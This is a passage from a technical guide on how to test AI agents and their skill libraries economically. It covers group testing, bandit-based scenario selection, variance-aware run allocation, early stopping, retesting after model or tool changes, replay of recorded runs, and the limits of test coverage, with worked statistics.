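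### Finding a few harmful skills by testing groups

When only a few skills are likely to be harmful, developers can also test them in groups. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the idea to Robert Dorfman, who proposed it in 1943 for finding soldiers with syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several soldiers and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, none of them has syphilis, and if it is positive, the laboratory tests each soldier separately.

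If a share β of items is harmful and each group has m items, this takes an average of 1/m + 1 − (1 − β)ᵐ tests per item. For 200 skills, the best group sizes give these totals:

| Share of skills that are harmful | Best group size | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 39 |
| 5% | 5 | 85 |
| 10% | 4 | 119 |
| 20% | 3 | 164 |
| 31% or more | 1 | 200 |

Repeated splitting is faster when harmful skills are very rare. Developers test the whole set, and if it fails, they test half of it. If that half passes, the problem must be in the other half. This finds one harmful skill among 200 in at most nine tests. Once more than about 38% of skills are harmful, no method beats testing them one by one, even if it uses earlier results to choose each test.

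These figures assume that a test always gives the right answer. With an agent, each test needs many runs. Suppose that one skill lowers the pass rate from 90% to 70%. To keep the chance of error at 1% per test, developers need about 163 runs for each group of skills, plus a single set of 163 runs without skills. Nine tests take about 1,630 runs in total and have at least a 91% chance of finding the skill. Testing all 200 skills separately would take about 32,800 runs.

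Random switching does even better in this example. About 600 runs would give a 99% chance of detecting the skill and at most a 1% chance of blaming any of the other 199, because every run provides evidence about every skill, whereas simple splitting does not reuse earlier results. More advanced splitting methods, such as those in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021), allow for wrong test results. Simple splitting is most useful when the failure happens nearly every time, because one run per group is then enough.

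Agents violate another common assumption of group testing, that the result depends only on the harmful items in the group. A group can fail just because its list of skills is long or is missing one that another skill needs, and it can pass despite containing a harmful skill because the agent didn't open that skill.

Splitting can also miss a harmful combination. If a failure needs two components and splitting puts them in different halves, both halves will pass. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such combination in an agent that wrote its own code to play Gomoku, in which the first player with five stones in a row wins. The agent's skills could find winning moves, but the script that called them put blocking the opponent first. In 20 games against one opponent, the agent missed every chance to win in one move.

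Wei and colleagues use delta debugging to find which edits caused a failure. The method removes different parts of a failing set and keeps any smaller set that still fails. It stops when removing any single remaining item would make the failure disappear, so it can find a pair of items that cause a failure together as well as a single item that causes one alone. It requires a failure that developers can reproduce reliably, and in the worst case the number of tests grows with the square of the number of items.

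## Choosing the next test from earlier results

Repeated splitting uses each result to decide which skills to test next. Developers can divide a whole evaluation budget the same way among scenarios, each of which is a test task with its starting conditions. If a payment scenario fails its first two runs and a search scenario passes its first ten, the next run is probably more useful on the payment scenario. But two runs are weak evidence, and developers who react too strongly to them may never find out that another scenario is worse.

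Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull may win money and also gives information about that machine's odds. In testing, the machines are scenarios and the prizes are failures.

### Thompson sampling

One well-known solution is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. For tests that either pass or fail, it keeps a Beta(α, β) distribution for each scenario, which describes how plausible each failure rate is. Every scenario starts at Beta(1, 1), where all failure rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. Each failure adds 1 to α and each pass adds 1 to β, so a scenario with two failures and one pass has a Beta(3, 2) distribution. The average of the distribution is α / (α + β), which is 60% in this example.

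To choose each run, a program follows four steps:

1. Draw a random failure rate from each scenario's distribution.
2. Multiply it by a score for the harm a failure would do.
3. Run the scenario with the highest product.
4. Update that scenario's distribution with the result.

The product is a risk exposure, but with a random draw in place of a fixed probability. Here are four runs of an invented example with three scenarios:

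| Run | Search for flights (harm 1) | Change a seat (harm 3) | Cancel a booking (harm 5) | Scenario run | Result | New distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 | 0.40 × 5 = 2.00 | Cancel | Pass | Beta(1, 2) |
| 2 | 0.62 × 1 = 0.62 | 0.71 × 3 = 2.13 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 | Seat | Fail | Beta(2, 1) |
| 3 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.60 × 3 = 1.80 | 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 | Cancel | Pass | Beta(1, 3) |
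| 4 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | 0.74 × 3 = 2.22 | 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 | Seat | Fail | Beta(3, 1) |

The fifth run has about an 81% chance of going to the seat change, a 19% chance of going to the cancellation and less than a 1% chance of going to the search. A rule that picked the highest average would always choose the seat change. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives a similar example with three actions, which the method chooses with probabilities of 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Thompson sampling keeps trying an action that might be the best, but not one that almost certainly isn't.

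Updating after every run would be slow, because each run would have to wait for the one before it. A company could instead draw 256 scenarios at a time, run them in parallel and then update, which takes 40 rounds for 10,000 runs. Since the draws are random, each round will usually cover several scenarios.

### A trial on airline scenarios

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested this method on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, 50 from τ-bench and 20 of their own. They first recorded 824 runs of an older model, GPT-4o, with 6 to 17 runs per scenario. They then replayed the results offline. Whenever a method chose a scenario, they gave it one of that scenario's recorded results, using each result at most once per replay. They ran the replay 30 times with the results in different orders.

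A failure scored 5 if the scenario called for an irreversible action, 4 if it called for a change with a payment or confirmation, 3 if it called for any other change and 1 if it called only for reading information. The researchers compared each method's total score with that of an oracle, which is given all the results in advance and picks the highest-scoring scenarios.

After each run, the main method also fits a statistical model to predict failures in scenarios it has not run, using features such as whether a scenario involves a payment. Each prediction counts as much as two runs of the scenario itself, so real results soon outweigh it.

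| Method | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform testing | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × harm | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 runs, the main method, which uses Thompson sampling, recovered 86% of the oracle's score, compared with 25% for uniform testing. A simple risk ranking, which multiplies each scenario's failure rate so far by its harm score, reached 82%, so most of the gain did not require Thompson sampling. The two methods' scores differ by about ten points, or two failures of irreversible actions. The ranking treats untested scenarios as certain to fail, and picks a scenario at random 10% of the time. It responds to results,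 although Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call it static because the harm scores are fixed. They did not test a ranking fixed entirely in advance.

The adaptive methods' advantage over uniform testing shrinks as the budget grows, partly because the supply of recorded runs is limited. By 700 runs, every method has used 85% of them. The limit also forces the adaptive methods to switch scenarios once they have used all the recorded results for one. Live testing has no such limit, so an adaptive method could keep running a scenario that fails every time indefinitely.

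GPT-4o also failed about 42% of the time, so the methods had many failures to learn from. If a payment tool fails once in 1,000 runs, hundreds of runs will usually pass without a failure, and Thompson sampling's choices will depend mainly on the harm scores.

### Counting distinct failures

All these methods try to maximize the same total:

Σ (harm score of the scenario × 1 if the run fails, or 0 if it passes)

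This counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same scenario. The reported costs and failures per dollar imply that the main method found about 44 failures in its first 50 runs, compared with 22 for uniform testing. Uniform testing visits each scenario once before repeating any, so its 22 failures were in 22 different scenarios. The main method's 44 failures could in principle have come from just three scenarios, because some scenarios had 17 recorded runs. Those 44 failures had an average harm score of about 4.9, so nearly all involved scenarios with irreversible actions.

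The main method may therefore have found fewer different problems than uniform testing, though more serious ones. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. Repeating a test can show how often a problem occurs and whether a fix has worked. But developers who already know that seat changes fail will usually learn more from testing something else.

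If only the first failure of each scenario counts, a scenario's value drops to zero once it fails. In the worked example, the fourth run would then test the cancellation, which has a product of 1.05, instead of repeating the seat change. The cancellation has the higher harm score and has passed only twice.

This goes too far if a scenario can fail in several ways. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes an algorithm, Good-UCB, that looks for new items instead of repeated successes. For each source, it estimates the chance that the next draw will produce something new, adds a margin for uncertainty and chooses the source with the highest total. The estimate comes from the Good–Turing method, which in its basic form is

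chance of something new ≈ number of items seen exactly once / number of draws

Suppose one scenario fails in 20 of 30 runs, always by charging the wrong card. No type of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next run will show a new type is 0/30. Another scenario fails in three of 30 runs, but in three different ways, so its estimate is 3/30, or 10%. If both had the same harm score, Thompson sampling would favour the first, while Good-UCB would favour the second. To use Good-UCB, developers have to sort failures by cause, which takes time and judgment.

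### Estimating an average pass rate

A method that looks for failures overstates how often the agent fails. In the airline trial, 44 failures in 50 runs would suggest a failure rate of nearly 90%, about twice the real rate. To report an average failure rate, a company needs a separate set of runs.

It then has to decide between testing more tasks and repeating the same ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, divide the variance of an average score into two parts. With n tasks, T runs of each and a total budget of B = nT runs, it is

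variance = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / B

where σ_b² measures how much tasks differ in difficulty and σ_w² how much results vary between runs of the same task. The budget fixes the second part, but using more tasks reduces the first. The researchers give an example with 400 runs in which σ_b² is five times σ_w². Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower it by another 47%.

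The ratio of five is higher than any in their experiments, where it ranged from about 0.4 to 3.4. But even at a ratio of 0.4, using 100 tasks instead of 10 would reduce the standard error by about 61%. In practice, the number of available tasks limits how far the error can be reduced this way.

Once a company has run out of new tasks, it can still choose which ones to repeat. A task with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p) per run, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. To estimate the average pass rate as precisely as possible, Neyman allocation runs each task in proportion to its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). A task with a pass rate of 50% gets about 3.6 times as many runs as one at 2% or 98%. A task that always fails gets no runs under this method, whereas in the airline trial such a scenario is the top choice.

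Nobody knows the pass rates in advance, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, first run every task a few times and then use the results to allocate the remaining runs. They tested this method on six language models and 18 sets of questions in mathematics, science and coding. Compared with running every task equally often, it reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with eight runs per task and 33.6% with 64. Allocating runs using the true pass rates would have reduced it by about 60%. The models answered questions rather than working as agents, so the reduction may differ for agents.

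The same principle applies to groups of tasks. Each group should get runs in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. If all 200 items in the company's library vary equally, this gives the even split of 50 runs each, which is a good way to estimate the average but a poor way to reduce risk.

A small first round can also mislead. If a group passes both of its first two runs, its estimated standard deviation is zero, and a simple rule based on that estimate will never test it again. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) found that such rules can increase the squared error more than tenfold. They propose a form of Thompson sampling that draws a plausible variance for each group instead of a failure rate. On a pass/fail benchmark, its efficiency was within about 15% of the best possible allocation.

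Repeats also show how uncertain the average is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimated the average score of 4,400 recorded outputs, five for each of 880 coding tasks, from a sample of 1,100. The sample contained one output from every task and a second from 220 randomly chosen tasks. If the pairs nearly always agree, the unused outputs probably agree too, so the confidence interval can be narrower. Compared with choosing 1,100 outputs at random, this method gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model setups, with a median reduction of 30.6% across all 16.

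For agents, however, the same method gave narrower intervals in only six of 144 conditions. Those conditions allowed up to two attempts per run, and the budget had to cover both even when the first attempt decided the result. A company should therefore try the method on its own past results before relying on it.

### Choosing between agents

When a company compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks, only the tasks where the results differ help it choose. If the results differ on m tasks and one version wins all of them, the chance of a result this one-sided between equally good versions is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. This is 6.25% for five tasks and 3.1% for six, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six tasks with differing results.

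Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that a test with n tasks cannot confirm a difference smaller than 6/n. With 48 software repair tasks, that is 12.5 percentage points. On those tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78 to run and scored 14.6 points more than one that cost $34.16, but the difference was not statistically significant because each agent solved some tasks that the other did not. Across seven benchmarks, they compared each agent that no cheaper agent could match with the next more expensive such agent. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, the improvement was not statistically significant.

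*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would need to detect the effect of a change. With 60 tasks, a change that truly fixes 5% of them has a 7.9% chance of producing a significant result. For an 80% chance, the developer needs 157 tasks, or 800 if the change fixes only 1%.

These figures assume that the change breaks nothing. In *The Regression Tax*, skills fixed 12.6% of tasks and broke 7.4%, for a net gain of 5.2 points. By a standard formula, detecting that gain with 80% probability would take about 570 tasks. Existing benchmarks often can't resolve such close comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of models that scored within two points of each other. For six of the pairs, none of four statistical tests found a significant difference.

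With many candidates, developers can save money by dropping the weak ones early. In successive halving, they spend the same amount on each agent, remove the worse half and repeat with the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method on 34 agents. Testing all of them on all 48 tasks would have cost $5,400. Successive halving made an acceptable choice 80% of the time for $354, or 6.6% of that. Testing all the agents on randomly chosen tasks cost $756 to reach the same rate.

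A choice counted as acceptable if the agent was within the price limit and did not score significantly below the best affordable agent. This standard is generous when so few differences are significant. On another benchmark, no two agents differed significantly, so any affordable agent counted as a success. Even with a quarter of the full budget, successive halving picked the highest-scoring affordable agent on the repair tasks only 60.5% of the time, although its choices scored only 1.4 points lower on average. The main replay also assumed that developers know the cost of each run in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of seven benchmarks, rather than cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven.

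*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, July 2026) examines how much of a benchmark developers must run to reach the same decision they would reach by running all of it. Huang replayed public results in random order and counted a partial test as sufficient if it rarely gave the wrong answer, covered every group of tasks in roughly the right proportion, and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided.

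| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to tell which agent scores higher | Share needed to tell whether one leads by more than ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench (airline, retail and telecom) | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | More than 95% | 35% |

No single percentage of tasks is enough for all benchmarks. After 25% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the decisions made so far were usually right, but 94% of comparisons were still undecided. Running the cheapest tasks first was worse. On τ-bench, the cheapest 25% of tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost but never covered all three fields in the required proportions, and some of the resulting decisions were wrong.

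Huang treats the complete benchmark's decision as correct. But a benchmark's score can change by several points when developers rerun it, so a partial test can lead to the same decision as the complete benchmark and still rank the worse agent higher.

### Stopping runs early

Developers can also save money by stopping a run early. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps checking its work. The paper's system tries to recognize such cases with two small statistical models, one to predict success and one to predict failure, trained on past runs of other agents on the same benchmark. After each step, the models use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and edits to update their predictions. If either prediction is confident enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

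On SWE-bench Verified, with a confidence threshold of 95%, the system stopped about 35% of runs early and was right on 95% of those. This saved 26% of all steps and changed agents' pass rates by an average of 1.1 percentage points. If cost is proportional to the number of steps, the budget for 10,000 full runs would cover about 13,500 runs with early stopping. On two other benchmarks, the system saved 18% to 25% of steps and changed pass rates by about one to two percentage points. The savings were smallest when the training data contained no runs from the same harness.

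A new skill with new tasks has no past runs to learn from. Such predictors may also learn how hard each task is rather than what makes a particular run fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates will rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one 90% of the time across all 20 runs, but only 50% of the time between runs of the same task, which is no better than chance.

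In comparisons between runs of the same task, early predictions from several existing methods scored only 50% to 55%. Using predictions to stop runs became worthwhile when they scored about 84% to 93%. With a fixed budget, using the predictions to decide which tasks should get more runs worked better than using them to stop runs.

A predictor that mainly detects which tasks are hard can still estimate an average pass rate well. It is less suitable for testing whether a new skill helps, because it may record a failure on a task that older agents usually failed but an agent with the skill would have solved. An agent can also cause harm after a predicted success, for example by paying an invoice correctly and then paying it again. Developers should therefore let runs finish when they involve irreversible actions.

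### Scenarios that received few runs

Adaptive testing can leave some scenarios with very little evidence. In the worked example, the flight search received no runs and the cancellation received only two, both of which passed. Under the cancellation's Beta(1, 3) distribution, there is still a 5% chance that it fails more than 63% of the time. Giving every scenario a minimum number of runs, as in the risk-based allocation, would reduce this uncertainty.

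Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against substituting adaptive testing for broad coverage. If a scenario received few runs because it had not yet failed, developers should record it as unexamined at that testing budget rather than safe.

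## What to test again after a change

The company cannot rerun every test each time it changes a tool, a skill or the model, so it has to work out which earlier results still hold.

In ordinary software, developers can often limit retesting by recording which functions each test executes. This is called regression test selection. If a programmer edits a function that converts currencies, and 40 of 1,000 tests execute it, only those 40 need to run again. The other 960 would execute the same code as before and give the same result. Developers can also choose the order of the 40, starting with tests that failed recently or that execute most of the edited code, so that they are more likely to find a fault before time runs out.

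The method works because code that a program does not execute cannot affect its result, and because a test that passed once will normally pass again if nothing relevant has changed. Neither assumption holds for agents. The model reads the description of every skill, so a new description can affect tasks in which the agent never opens that skill. A new model can make every decision differently. An agent can also fail a task it passed yesterday, even if nothing has changed.

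### Which earlier results still hold

| Change | Results that still hold | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code | Runs that never called the tool | Direct tests of the tool, then tasks that use it |
| Skill instructions | Runs that never opened the skill | Tasks on which the agent opens it |
| Tool or skill description | None with certainty | Tasks for that item and similar ones, plus a random sample |
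| New item | None with certainty | The same, plus tests of the new item |
| Harness | Direct tests of tools | Everything, if the change affects what the model reads |
| Model | Direct tests of tools | Everything |

Tool code and skill instructions are the easiest cases. They make no difference until the agent calls the tool or opens the skill. If the agent does so in a share *u* of its runs of a task, then

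pass rate = u × (pass rate when it uses the item) + (1 − u) × (pass rate when it does not)

The edit can change only the first of the two pass rates on the right, so it can move the overall rate by at most *u*. In Tank and Nama's experiment, GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill on at most 1% of spreadsheet tasks, so rewriting the instructions in those skills could have moved its pass rate by only about one point. Logs give only an estimate of *u*. An agent that never used an item in 50 runs of a task might still use it in up to about 6% of future runs.

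There is no such limit for descriptions, so developers have to guess which tasks are most at risk. They can check that guess against the random sample. For tools from outside suppliers, a company can save each description and automatically compare it with the current one. The company cannot see when a supplier changes the code behind a description, but it can detect many such changes without using any runs by calling the tool directly with fixed inputs.

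Small changes to a harness can have large effects. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) measured two edits that developers had made to the prompts of Mini-SWE-agent, a harness for software repair. One edit mainly renamed the command for submitting finished work and told the agent it could not continue afterwards. With the same model, the agent then solved 50.6% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, down from 56.4%. The other edit replaced a strict text format for commands with ordinary tool calls, and the share solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. The drop is about as large as the widest variation that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs, but the rise is far too large to be chance.

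After such changes, Zhou recommends repeating a fixed set of tests made up of important cases and past failures. Developers look for new factual errors, weaker refusals and similar breaches, but the new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word.

### Whether skills still help with a new model

A company that upgrades its model would like to keep its evidence about which skills work, and some results are encouraging. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), skills that a system developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the pass rates of six other models by about 35 to 44 percentage points. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), a library built with GPT-4o helped all six models that used it, though on simulated household tasks success rates improved by as little as 3.1% and as much as 80.8%.

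Other experiments found more harm. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 comparisons in which one model used a skill generated with another. The skill raised the score by more than five points in 42% of them and lowered it in 30%. Skills that the system had already disabled counted as harmless, so the share of harmful skills would probably be higher if they were excluded.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same spreadsheet skill on six models. The skill improved every model's score, by amounts ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. Another skill, based on the experience of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. From the transcripts, the researchers concluded that skills led GPT-5.4 to check its work more, but led Qwen3.5-9B to attempt complicated procedures that it carried out less reliably.

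A likely explanation, from *WikiSkill* (2026), is that general procedures carry over between models, while workarounds for one model's weaknesses can make another perform worse. Skills from two smaller Qwen models raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.0% to 67.5% with one model's skills and 73.9% with the other's. A skill that carries over can still help less than one made for the new model. In *CoEvoSkills*, GPT-5.2 scored 65.0% with the skills from Opus and 69.8% with its own.

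A common measure compares two models' total scores, which makes it hard to tell how much of a skill's benefit survives a change of model. In *SkillAdam* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini kept an average of 81.3% of the score that GPT-5.5 reached with the same skills, but that figure also reflects GPT-5.4-mini being a weaker model.

Old results are a reasonable first guess about whether a skill will help a new model, but a poor guide to how much it will help. They are most useful for deciding what to retest first. Wang and colleagues repeated their measurements for each model because a skill's effect depends on the model that uses it.

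### Testing a few tasks from each group

A new model or harness might affect any task. CASPER is a method for finding the tasks on which the agent got worse without running them all. It starts with the logs from a complete test of the old version and calculates ten measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the share of steps it spent on testing and how often it edited the same file. A search program then divides the test's 500 tasks into 52 to 60 groups, called slices, of 5 to 19 tasks each. It tries to group tasks on which the agent behaved similarly and nearly always had the same result. On average, 97% to 98% of the tasks in a slice had the same result, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods.

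After the change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each slice. With 52 slices, this takes 52 to 208 runs, or 10% to 42% of the full set. A statistical model trained on the old logs scores how successful each run's behaviour looks, and CASPER compares this score with the one for the same task before the change. Another model uses the change in failures to label each slice as worse, better or unchanged. CASPER ranks the slices labelled worse first, starting with those whose behaviour changed most.

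Muse and colleagues tested the ranking on the two prompt edits and two changes of model. The table shows the area under a curve that plots the share of worsened slices found against the share of the ranking checked. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the slices had worsened, which means even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.75.

| Change | Random order | One task per slice | Two | Three | Four |
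|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.447 | 0.481 | 0.525 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.409 | 0.468 | 0.485 | 0.520 | 0.598 |
| New submission instructions | 0.403 | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.603 | 0.577 |
| New command format | 0.426 | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.613 |

CASPER beat random order in every case, by 8% to 49%, but the table shows only the best of its 12 variants for each change. With three tasks per slice, the worst variant scored 0.367 on the Claude upgrade, which is below random order. The researchers didn't compare CASPER with any other method, such as ranking slices only by the number of new failures among the sampled tasks, so it is unclear whether its measures of behaviour add anything.

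The samples also came from the same recorded runs used to decide whether a slice had worsened, so a sample of four tasks from a slice of five contains most of the data behind that decision.

A slice could also get worse by chance, because it counted as worse if even one more task failed. If an agent passes each of six tasks 90% of the time and happened to pass all six in the first test, there is a 47% chance that it will fail at least one when developers repeat the test without changing anything. Chance may therefore explain some of the 12 slices, out of 60, that got worse with the new command format even though the overall score rose by 24.6 points. *GRASP* (2026) tests each proposed skill on equal numbers of tasks that previously passed and failed, so it has the same weakness if those earlier results come from single runs. Running the old and new versions side by side on the chosen tasks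 avoids this weakness but doubles the number of runs.

Muse and colleagues have not yet tested CASPER on changes to tools. Its measures of behaviour are also specific to software repair, so a company whose agent books travel or pays invoices would have to design its own.

### Lasting tests for each skill

Developers, and sometimes agents themselves, rewrite skills to handle new tasks, and a rewrite can make a skill fail at tasks it used to handle. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill its own set of eight tests, which later edits must also pass. A language model writes the tests from up to 64 of the skill's past runs. Some check the answer, some check that the agent took a necessary step, and others check that it didn't repeat a mistake seen in failed runs.

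In the paper's example, an edit improved how a skill ranks search results but accidentally dropped the step that removes duplicates. The answers were still right when there were no duplicates, so only a test for the missing step revealed the problem.

The system accepts an edit that passes every test and rejects one that fails more than half of them on critical points. Otherwise it allows up to three repairs. The tests stay the same during repairs. Of the repaired versions the system accepted, 9% made old tasks worse, compared with 24% when it wrote new tests to suit each version.

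Yi and colleagues tried the system with four methods of rewriting skills on three benchmarks. Accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher than without the tests, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. In a library of 200 skills, the tests added 14.8% to 19.7% to the running time, depending on how the system refreshed them. In a separate check of 600 edits, half of them harmful, the system missed 11% of the harmful edits and blocked 8% of the others. The tests also helped 18 graduate students judge edits. The students were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changed text, and 84.6% when they also saw the tests.

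The protection depends on what the tests cover. An old task that resembled one of the tests got worse after 4% of accepted edits, while a task that resembled none got worse after 18%. Each test also belongs to a single skill. The system accepts a new skill without testing it, so it does not check whether the new skill's description draws the agent away from older skills. When developers changed two skills that shared a helper, joint tests caught 71% of the regressions that the separate tests had missed, but only 52% for groups of five connected skills. The system was much less accurate with irreversible actions, and it does not cover changes of model.

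### Replaying a recorded run

Developers can test some changes without calling a model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. Developers can then run one component with new code and take the other components' outputs from the recording.

In one example, a user wanted to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A replay sends the model's recorded request to the repaired tool and checks that the tool refuses it. Replaying all six incidents in the study took less than four milliseconds.

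The tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code for all six incidents. However, Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated models. In a harder test, they introduced 192 small changes into the repaired tools, one at a time. The replays caught 51, and none of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of those 141 did not change the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. A payment tool therefore needs recordings with several amounts, currencies and accounts.

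A recording also contains only the path that the agent took. When the repaired tool refuses to sell 1,000 shares, the agent might ask the user what they meant, give up, or split the sale into smaller orders that the tool accepts. The recording cannot show which of these the agent would do, because the model wrote the recorded next step after a successful sale. Chronicle reports an error if a replayed component is called more or fewer times than in the recording, but it does not detect when the same calls happen in a different order.

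Developers can let the model continue live from the point of the change, but the test then costs money and varies from run to run like any other live test. They have to do this for a new description, skill or model, because these affect the model's choices, which a recording holds fixed. Replay is most useful for tool code and for checks built into the harness.

### A year of retesting for 200 items

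The company's budget of 10,000 runs per release comes to 120,000 runs a year if it releases monthly. Retesting all 200 items with 50 runs each takes 10,000 runs. When a description changes, the company retests that item and the ten most similar ones, which takes 550 runs. The numbers of changes in this example are invented.

| Change | Times a year | Runs each time | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
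| New model | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| New prompts in the harness | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Edited description | 40 | 550 | 22,000 |
| Changed tool code | 120 | 50 | 6,000 |
| Edited skill instructions | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | 93,000 |

Retesting uses 78% of the budget and leaves 27,000 runs for new items. If each new item needs 1,000 runs, half for its own tasks and half to retest the ten most similar items, the company can add 27 items a year. Each additional model upgrade reduces that number by ten. With seven upgrades instead of four, retesting alone would exceed the budget.

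Each new item also adds to later retesting. The 93,000 runs come to 465 per item per year. If that rate holds, retesting will use the entire budget once the library reaches about 258 items.

The company could save runs by retesting in two stages. After a new model or harness, it would run each item ten times, then give another 40 runs to any item that failed three or more times. The ten irreversible items would always get all 50 runs. If every item still has a 90% pass rate, about 7% of the other items will fail three or more of their first ten runs by chance, and the retest will take about 2,900 runs instead of 10,000. Over six such changes, this would save about 42,000 runs, enough to test 42 more new items.

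The first stage would flag 95% of the items whose pass rate had fallen from 90% to 50%, but only 32% of those whose rate had fallen to 80%. Using all 50 runs, with a similar rate of false alarms, the company would flag about 69% of the smaller drops.

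## What coverage and a clean test record show

If all the company's test runs pass, the value of that result depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the tests exercised, which software engineers measure with coverage. It also depends on the number of runs, because a few passes cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate.

### When a set of tests is enough

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked when passing a set of tests would prove a program correct. They studied rules for choosing tests, such as running every line of code at least once. They called a rule reliable if the test sets that satisfy it either all pass or all find a failure, and valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one of those sets reveals it. If a rule is both reliable and valid, one passing test set proves the program correct, because a fault would have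 made every test set that satisfies the rule fail.

Developers rarely know whether a rule has both properties, because that depends on which faults the program might contain. Suppose a program should double a number but squares it by mistake. A test with 2 runs every line and passes, because doubling and squaring 2 both give 4, but a test with 3 runs the same lines and fails.

Elaine Weyuker's *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) sets out properties that any sensible standard for test adequacy should have. One is that adding a test to an adequate set should never make the set inadequate. Another is that tests can be adequate for two components separately but inadequate for the two combined. Thorough separate tests of a file reader and an email tool therefore do not show that an agent can safely use them together.

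According to the survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Hong Zhu, Patrick Hall and John May, 1997), developers can use a test adequacy standard as a stopping rule, to decide whether they have tested enough, or as a measurement, to score their tests from 0% to 100%. Coverage percentages are measurements, but many teams turn them into stopping rules by setting a target such as 80%.

### Coverage and fault detection

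A test cannot find a fault in code it never runs, so test suites with higher coverage should find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this in five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the developers' own tests. They then made thousands of mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

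Across suites of all sizes, coverage and the share of mutants detected rose together, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.95. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was always lower, falling from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI and to about zero for Joda Time. Larger suites cover more code and also detect more mutants, which explains much of the original correlation. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than the share of lines run. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage helps developers find untested code, but that high coverage does not show that the tests are good.

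Holmes later co-authored a reply to this kind of analysis, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It points out that developers add tests to check a feature or reach an untested branch, not to reach a certain number of tests, so suites grow partly because coverage grows. Comparing only suites of equal size therefore removes much of the variation in coverage, which necessarily weakens its correlation with fault detection.

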